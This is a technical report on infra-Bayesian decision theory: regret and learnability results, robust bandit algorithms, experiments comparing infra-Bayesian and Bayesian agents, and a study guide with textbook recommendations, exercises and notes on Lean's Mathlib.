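The regret of a policy on a hypothesis is the highest worst-case utility any policy achieves on that hypothesis, minus the worst-case utility this policy achieves. A family of hypotheses is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret on every hypothesis tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a countable family is learnable and a prior gives every member positive weight, then policies that maximize the prior-weighted average of worst-case utilities learn the family.

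The proof uses only the weighted average of regret over the hypotheses. The maximizing policies have an average regret no higher than that of the policies that learn the family. For any ε > 0, finitely many hypotheses carry all but ε of the weight. The learning policies' regret tends to 0 on each of these, and the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε, so their average regret tends to 0, and so does that of the maximizing policies. Since regret is never negative, the maximizing policies' regret on a hypothesis of weight w is at most their average regret divided by w. For example, if the average is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.008 on a hypothesis of weight 1/8. On a hypothesis of weight 1/1024, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the maximum possible regret.

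We need topology here only to ensure that exact maximizers exist, and learning the family doesn't require them. Policies within 1 − γ of the best average also learn the family, because the extra error tends to 0 as γ → 1.

A countable family is also learnable if every finite subfamily is. For each N, once γ is close enough to 1, some policy has regret below 1/N on each of the first N hypotheses, so we can use these policies and increase N slowly as γ approaches 1. Irreversible mistakes are the obstacle to learning. If pressing L first breaks the lamp forever under one hypothesis and pressing R first does so under another, no policy has low regret on both, even if the spaces are compact.

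#### Translating between hypotheses

A hypothesis can be a map from policies to beliefs, or a set of distributions over destinies that doesn't take a policy as input. Kosoy and Appel turn such a set into a map by updating it on the event that the agent's actions follow a given policy, assigning the best possible utility outside that event. Nirvana, the imagined outcome of very high reward, then appears automatically, because contradicting the hypothesis gives the agent maximum utility.

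This can go wrong if the hypothesis predicts the agent's own choice. Suppose pressing L is worth 0.4 and pressing R is worth 0, and the hypothesis is a single distribution under which the agent presses L with probability 0.9. The translated value of L is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46, while that of R is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. The agent therefore presses R only because the hypothesis assigns R a low probability. To avoid this, the hypothesis must leave the agent's choice open, for example by containing one distribution that gives L probability 1 and another that gives R probability 1. The worst-case values of L and R are then 0.4 and 0, so the agent presses L.

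When there are infinitely many steps, the function that equals the agent's utility on the event and 1 elsewhere is only lower semicontinuous. Kosoy and Appel extend expectations to such functions. One way to do this is to take the supremum of the expectations of all continuous functions below the given one. Compactness ensures that this supremum equals the worst-case expectation over the set of beliefs.

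Infinite rewards cause a topological problem even in a finite game. Suppose a transparent box holds $100 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box when it sees the box full. A second box always holds $1, and the predictor errs with probability ε. The agent's policy is to take only the first box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. As before, the hypothesis also includes environments defined for other policies, each of which sends the agent to Nirvana if it deviates from the policy for that environment.

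In one of these environments, the prediction is that the agent always takes both boxes. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, the agent's expected reward there is 1 − ε + εN. In the environment where the agent's policy is predicted correctly, it is 100(1−ε) + ε. The correct environment is the worst case only if N is at least 99/ε − 98, which is $9,802 at ε = 0.01 and $98,902 at ε = 0.001. An infinite N works for every positive ε, but at ε = 0 the agent can never contradict the false prediction, and its expected reward in that environment drops from infinity to $1. To handle perfect predictors, Kosoy and Appel allow outcomes of infinitesimal probability. They also use a finer topology, in which distributions that allow Nirvana can't converge to one that excludes it, so the topology is part of the problem description as well as a tool for proofs.

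### What the published regret bounds assume

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, gave the first regret bound for this kind of agent. In each round, the agent chooses an *arm*, or action, and an adversary chooses a distribution over outcomes from that arm's credal set. The agent doesn't know the credal sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses about them. Kosoy measures regret against the value of the game between agent and adversary. The main results concern hypotheses that can be described by finitely many real numbers, and regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds.

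That bound also depends on how sharply the constraints in a hypothesis cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose this set is a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis is that the mean outcome lies on a certain line through it. A line at distance c from the center meets the disc in a chord of half-length √(1−c²). Moving the line from c = 0.60 to c = 0.61 shortens the half-length by less than 0.008, but moving it from 0.99 to 1 shortens it by 0.141. The chord changes continuously throughout, yet near the edge a small error in the hypothesis causes a large error in the worst case. Regret bounds need a limit on how fast the worst case changes, which continuity alone does not provide.

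#### Estimating credal sets with a market

Appel and Kosoy learn credal sets from data using an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits reliably if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate is far from it. The market's odds are set so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than that total, so the estimate can't stay far from a true hypothesis for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1), is at most about 12.2 over any number of rounds.

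Accuracy in this sense isn't enough when hypotheses are sets. Suppose a true hypothesis requires only that an arm's average reward be at least 0.7. If the actual average is 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, its predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market overestimates rewards. With the same 1% chance of failure, the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

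The estimator needs finitely many hypotheses and observations. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose N models such that every hypothesis is within ε of one of them, enlarge each model to include everything within ε, and run the market on the enlarged models. The error bound then contains the terms 2 ln(2N/δ) and 8Tε², where δ is the chance of failure. If the class is compact in the relevant distance, N is finite for every ε, but the bound is useful only if we also know how fast N grows as ε shrinks.

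For episodic robust Markov decision processes, the model class has infinitely many dimensions, so each model is replaced with a weaker one. In each state, the weaker model uses a single inequality to constrain only one recommended action. For T episodes of length H with S states and A actions, the resulting regret bound grows roughly as H√(S³AT), whereas an earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

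#### A learner that runs in polynomial time

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems. In this class, the arms and outcomes form Euclidean balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating an arm x to its possible mean outcomes y. The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the true equations lie in an unknown subspace. The learner represents its information about this subspace with an ellipsoid and penalizes outcomes by how far they lie outside the ellipsoid.

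The learner plays the arm with the best worst-case score until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid at least doubles each time, so the learner changes arms only about log T times. The regret is roughly λ for each change plus 1/λ for each round, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Setting λ = √T gives a total regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors.

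An earlier version, which usually changed arms only after fixed blocks of rounds, had regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the improved version, ignoring constants and logarithms. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

This algorithm uses little topology. To choose an arm, the learner must maximize a minimum, and Sion's theorem lets it rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. The theorem applies because the sets of outcomes are compact and convex, even though the other variable ranges over an unbounded set.

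The problem becomes NP-hard if a simplex replaces the ball of outcomes, or if a general polytope replaces the ball of arms. A ball and a simplex of the same dimension are both compact and convex, and each can be continuously deformed into the other, so no topological assumption can distinguish the tractable problem from the hard one. Kosoy and Pathak also give a class in which planning is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still computationally hard.

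### Experiments with a finite agent

Topology plays almost no part in the agent of Aryal and colleagues, which stores a belief as finitely many a-measures. Updating is linear before the final rescaling, so it never creates new extreme points, and the agent only has to update the ones it has. When they tested the agent with a single a-measure in four two-armed problems, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

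In the next experiment, an unknown mechanism chose the reward probabilities anew at each step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents did worse in their own worst cases, but each of these had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, so this experiment doesn't show an advantage over a Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior.

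They also tested Newcomb's problem with $1 in a transparent box and either $10 or nothing in an opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average, while taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switched to taking only the opaque box when α exceeded 0.55. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

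The last experiment did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents assigned this a prior probability. The results for agents that always chose the arm they rated highest were:

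| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

*Thompson sampling*, which chooses arms by drawing hypotheses at random from the posterior, barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

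These figures fit runs of 100 steps with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. In a risky world, each pull loses an expected 10 to catastrophes and gains 0.4 in ordinary reward. A Bayesian that knew which arm gave more ordinary reward would choose the trapped arm only if it assigned risky worlds a probability below 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent protects against a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian that assigned risky worlds a prior of 10% would probably have avoided most of the damage too. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up almost the whole difference in reward between the arms at every step. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret grows linearly with time.

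### Was the general theory worth its cost?

Working in the general setting uncovered errors and concepts that a finite version would have missed. The false duality proof was discovered because Kosoy and Appel had extended the theory to noncompact spaces, where an expectation functional may not come from any set of measures. Repairing the error also settled which worst-case kernels they should allow on Polish spaces. The conditions on kernels hold automatically for finite sets, so studying an agent like Aryal and colleagues' would never have revealed them, but they matter for an agent with an unbounded sensor.

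The theory's generality made it harder to read and may have delayed work on algorithms. The first posts appeared in August 2020, the first regret bound in 2024 and the first working agent in 2026. The bounds use credal sets at a finite horizon, so they could have been proved before most of the general theory was developed. An early reader of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* struggled to see where its definitions were heading and asked for a worked example of an update. The post extending the theory to non-compact spaces had eight separate proof sections, and Kosoy and Appel, who signed it as Vanessa and Diffractor, advised readers to ask for a walkthrough.

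Appel later called *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* "a somewhat embarrassing post", with too many conditions and hacks, written before the ideas had become elegant. Every hypothesis in the post must meet nine conditions, and some kinds must meet a tenth. Appel traced much of the complexity to three choices. The post defined hypotheses on partial policies when full policies were enough. It used sets of measures, although expectation functionals can reduce pages of proof to a few lines. It also combined utilities between 0 and 1 with an infinite reward for Nirvana, so Nirvana needed special treatment throughout.

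None of these choices came from the topology of the history space, so removing the topology would not have made the post simple. Starting with credal sets and finite horizons would probably have produced algorithms sooner, but the published algorithms still handle only separate rounds or episodes. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps to future work, and Appel and Kosoy treat each episode as a single action. The theory of infinite histories provides definitions and existence theorems for an agent that acts in one world without resets, but it does not provide an efficient learner.

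## Textbooks and a study order

Kosoy has published a self-study list for the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. For analysis and probability, it lists chapters 1–4 of Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* and chapters 4–6 of Durrett's *Probability*. Most other entries cover computational complexity, bandits and reinforcement learning. Kosoy called the list flawed when publishing it and invited better suggestions, but still uses it with students.

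### What the reading list leaves out

Kreyszig's first four chapters cover metric spaces, normed spaces, the Hahn–Banach theorem and the uniform boundedness principle. Two sections of chapter 4 come close to a theory of beliefs. One describes the continuous linear functionals on C[a, b], and the other applies weak-* convergence to numerical integration.

The list assigns chapters 4–6 of Durrett without specifying the edition. These chapters cover random walks, martingales and Markov chains in the fourth edition, and martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems in the fifth. Both versions include the martingale theory behind Bayesian learning, but the assigned chapters don't include Durrett's introductions to measure theory (chapter 1), weak convergence (chapter 3) or the extension theorems (an appendix).

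The list has no text on Polish spaces, weak convergence of measures or optimal transport. It includes *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, but Kosoy assigns only parts that come after chapter 2, which introduces measure theory. *Measure Theory for Computer Scientists*, a guide by a researcher who came to the subject late, recommends that chapter as a first source.

### Which book for which tool

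Garling's *Analysis on Polish Spaces and an Introduction to Optimal Transportation* (2018) is a student text that covers all three missing subjects. It begins with the definition of a topological space and reaches the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem after about 300 pages. It covers measures on the space of bit sequences just before the Riesz theorem, so a reader can easily compare its treatment with the cylinder-set proof given earlier in this report. Its table of contents lists nothing on measurable selection.

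*Infinite Dimensional Analysis* by Aliprantis and Border (2006) covers a wider range of topics in a single reference, including finitely additive measures, the Hausdorff distance and measurable selection, but has no chapter on transport. The publisher recommends it to readers without an extensive background in functional analysis. *Measure Theory for Computer Scientists* gives better advice for a beginner, warning that Aliprantis and Border's book is not gentle and works best as a reference or after an easier book.

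For weak convergence, Billingsley's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (1999) assumes measure-theoretic probability and metric topology but no functional analysis. Sections 1, 2 and 5, about 25 pages in total, contain the portmanteau and Prokhorov theorems. Much of the rest concerns random functions, which matter here only if a sensor returns waveforms. Chapter 3 solves the earlier problem with discontinuous waveforms by using the *Skorohod topology*, which makes the space of waveforms with jumps Polish. Under this topology, two waveforms are also close if a small shift in time nearly aligns them. Parthasarathy's *Probability Measures on Metric Spaces* (1967) is an older alternative that includes the Borel isomorphism theorem. Chapon's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (2025) and van Gaans's *Notes of the seminar Evolution Equations in Probability Spaces* (2006) are lecture notes,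 and van Gaans's also cover disintegration and transport.

Kechris's *Classical Descriptive Set Theory* (1995) is the place to look up Polish and standard Borel spaces. It has over 400 exercises, but Holicky notes in a review that the proofs are often very brief and assume some experience. *Resources for Learning Measure Theory* (2019) suggests Srivastava's *A Course on Borel Sets* as a starting point.

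Villani proves the general duality theorem for transport in chapter 5 of *Optimal Transport* and covers the related distances in chapter 6. The publisher says PhD students can read the book without prior knowledge of the field. Readers who work only with beliefs about destinies won't need most of it, because they can use the tree formula. Kallenberg's *Foundations of Modern Probability* covers kernels and conditioning at a level suited to a second course. Bertsekas and Shreve's *Stochastic Optimal Control* is the standard source on universally measurable policies, but few readers will need it unless actions or observations are continuous.

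The numbers below refer to chapters and sections.

| Tool | Garling | Aliprantis and Border | Specialised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness and Cantor space | 3.3, 16.5 | 2.8, 2.14, 3.13 | Kechris 2–4 |
| Standard Borel spaces | – | – | Kechris 12, 15 |
| Separating hyperplanes | 9.2 | 5.10–5.13 | Kreyszig 4 |
| Signed measures, Riesz theorem | 15.2, 16.6 | 10, 14 | – |
| Weak convergence, tightness | 18.2–18.5 | 15 | Billingsley 1, 2, 5 |
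| KR distance | 20.3, 21.2 | – | Villani 5, 6 |
| Hausdorff distance | – | 3.16, 3.17, 7.11 | – |
| Kernels and conditioning | 16.10 | 19.2 | Kallenberg 8 |
| Measurable policies | – | 18.3 | Bertsekas and Shreve 7 |

### Enough to read Gelb's sequence

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is the recommended introduction to the theory and needs the least preparation. A reader can start with Kreyszig's chapter 1, then learn measure theory from *Bandit Algorithms* or Durrett's chapter 1. The first four sections of Billingsley's ten lectures from 1970 cover enough weak convergence, reaching Prokhorov's theorem by page 9. The section on the Hausdorff distance in Aliprantis and Border completes the preparation for the third part of the sequence, on causal laws.

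Part four introduces Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are credal sets, and discusses when an optimal policy need not depend on the time step. Proofs of such results usually rely on the contraction mapping theorem, which Kreyszig covers in chapter 5, just after the assigned chapters. Part five goes beyond credal sets but applies the new objects to small decision problems, so it probably needs no further reading.

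A reader who can do these exercises is ready to stop studying and start the sequence. Answers are in parentheses.

1. Show that the destinies in which the lamp never lights twice in a row form a compact set that contains no cylinder set. How many histories of length 5 can begin such a destiny? (416 of 1,024.)
2. Under "always L" in μ₁, what is the probability that the lamp first lights at an even-numbered step, counting from step 0? Show that this probability converges for any beliefs that converge weakly to this one. (5/6. The boundary of the event has probability 0.)
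3. The agent always presses L. Under one belief, a single coin toss decides whether the lamp lights at every step or never. Under another, a new toss decides each step. Find the KR distance at γ = 0.5. (1/3, although the expected discounted lamp utility is 1/2 under both.)
4. Consider the beliefs that give an event probability at least 0.6. Is this set weakly closed if the event is "the lamp lights at step 3"? "The lamp lights at some point"? "The lamp never lights"? (Yes, no, yes.)
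5. R lights the lamp with probability 0.4. L lights it always in one environment and never in another. Show that pressing L once, then repeating L after a light and switching to R forever after a dark step, learns this pair. (The regrets are 0 and 0.4(1−γ).)

### Enough to read the inframeasure posts

The older posts on infradistributions also require functional analysis. The relevant parts of Garling's book are chapter 9 on the Hahn–Banach theorem and weak topologies, section 11.2 on the Legendre transform, and the sections on signed measures, the Riesz theorem, disintegration and tightness. Kreyszig's chapter 4 can replace part of Garling's chapter 9. It helps to work with expectation functionals from the start.

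The reader can stop at Prokhorov's theorem and disintegration. These exercises test the new material:

1. Find the total variation norm of μ₁ − ½μ₂ under "always L", first for one step and then for whole destinies. (0.6 and 1.5.)
2. Let x be a fixed destiny, and let h(f) be the smaller of 3f(x) and (f(x) + 1)/2. Find the minimal a-measures. (Mass λ on x and b = 0.6 − 0.2λ, for λ from 0.5 to 3.)
3. At each step, L lights the lamp with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 that may depend on the history. Under "always L", find the lowest probability that the first three steps are all lit or all dark. Compare it with the case of a fixed unknown probability. (0.034 and 0.25.)
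4. The agent always presses L, and its credal set contains μ₁, μ₂ and their mixtures. Update on a light at step 0, with g = 0 and then g = 1, and find the worst-case probability of a light at step 1. (0.5 and 0.6875.)
5. A counter's expected reading at step t is at most 2^t under every hypothesis, and A is finite. Find a compact set of destinies that has probability at least 0.99 under all of them. (Readings of at most 200 × 4^t at each step t.)

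### Enough to prove new results

After that, the choice of books depends on the problem. For continuous observations, the chapters on probability measures, correspondences and measurable selection in Aliprantis and Border come first, followed by Bertsekas and Shreve if policies might not be Borel. For error bounds between hypotheses, Villani's chapters 5 and 6 are enough. For regret bounds, the most relevant readings are *Bandit Algorithms* and a 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han on the decision-estimation coefficient, both of which are on Kosoy's list. Since the theory has more existence theorems than efficient learners, a newcomer will probably contribute more by studying regret than by studying topology further.

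These exercises are closer to research:

1. Find a hypothesis and a utility for which taking the weak closure changes the maximin policy. (Let the first press decide everything. After L, the lamp lights exactly once, at an unknown time. After R, it lights at step 0 with probability 0.5 and never again. If the agent wants the lamp to light at some point, closure changes its choice from L to R.)
2. For finite A and O, measure the distance between two crisp causal laws by the largest Hausdorff distance between their credal sets over all policies. Prove that the causal laws form a compact space. (Start from the closed convex sets of environment parts.)
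3. L lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and R leaves it dark, but under hypothesis n, pressing R n times in a row makes it stay lit forever. Prove that this countable family is learnable, yet for γ near 1 every policy has a regret of about 1/12 or more on some hypothesis. (Compare a hypothesis for which γ^n is about 3/4 with one for which n is enormous.)
4. The first reading is uniform on [0, 1]. Prove that randomised policies can't produce any joint distribution of reading and first press that deterministic policies can't approximate weakly. Show that this fails if the reading is certain. (Divide [0, 1] into short intervals and press R on the right share of each.)

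### Which proofs to do by hand

A reader can safely use Tychonoff's theorem, the Hahn–Banach theorem, Carathéodory's theorem, the Borel isomorphism theorem and the full version of Sion's theorem without studying their proofs. The statements are short, many textbooks prove them, and the proofs contain little insight about agents. The reader still needs to check a theorem's assumptions each time they apply it, as the error in Kosoy and Appel's original duality proof shows.

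Other proofs are worth writing out because each step uses an assumption about the agent. The compactness proof for destinies shows exactly where infinitely many observations cause trouble. Proving the cylinder-set test for weak convergence teaches the finite-depth approximation that most later arguments use. The Riesz theorem on Cantor space shows how countable additivity follows from compactness. The KR formula is short enough to derive in an afternoon. The proof that a maximin policy exists is a good final test because it combines nearly all of these tools.

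Appel's repair of the duality on non-compact spaces calls for more caution because its proofs are still unpublished. Anyone who relies on it should at least prove the special case they need.

### What Lean's library contains

Mathlib now includes the Riesz–Markov theorem, Prokhorov's theorem, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and disintegration. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes about 10,000 lines of code on kernels and disintegration, which the library uses to define conditional and posterior distributions.

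*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) constructs a kernel from each finite history to its infinite continuations, not just one measure on the whole space, so it also covers histories of probability zero. Much of the difficulty lay in stating the theorem. On paper, one can write a product of n kernels with an ellipsis, but in Lean (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types, so the two ways of grouping three kernels give objects that can't be compared directly.

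In December 2025, Gouëzel proposed a version of Prokhorov's theorem for Mathlib that requires neither a metric nor a countable base of open sets. Another contributor's earlier version, which used sequences, required a countable base. According to the documentation for Mathlib's *Prokhorov theorem*, tight sets have compact closure on any Hausdorff space, where any two distinct points have disjoint open neighbourhoods. Mathlib's version of the converse requires a complete metric space with a countable base. A learner can use Mathlib to look up the assumptions for each direction.

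AI systems can now write long formal proofs, so checking a proof takes far less work than when people had to write every line. A learner can state an exercise in Lean, ask an AI system for a proof and be confident that the stated theorem is true. But the statement may not mean what the learner intended. For example, Degenne explains that Mathlib sets the parallel composition of two kernels to 0 unless both belong to a class called s-finite. This convention keeps formulas short, but a reader who doesn't know it could misread a theorem.

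Definitions are a greater risk in a young theory. Lean would accept a valid proof about Appel's condition on decreasing functions even if the condition were stated in its literal form, which is too strong. Formalising the unpublished proofs would establish whether they are correct, but someone would first have to settle the definitions, several of which Kosoy and Appel have already changed. A new definition is worth testing by hand before it is formalised, using an ordinary probability distribution, complete ignorance and the lower limit of the counter's utilities as test cases.
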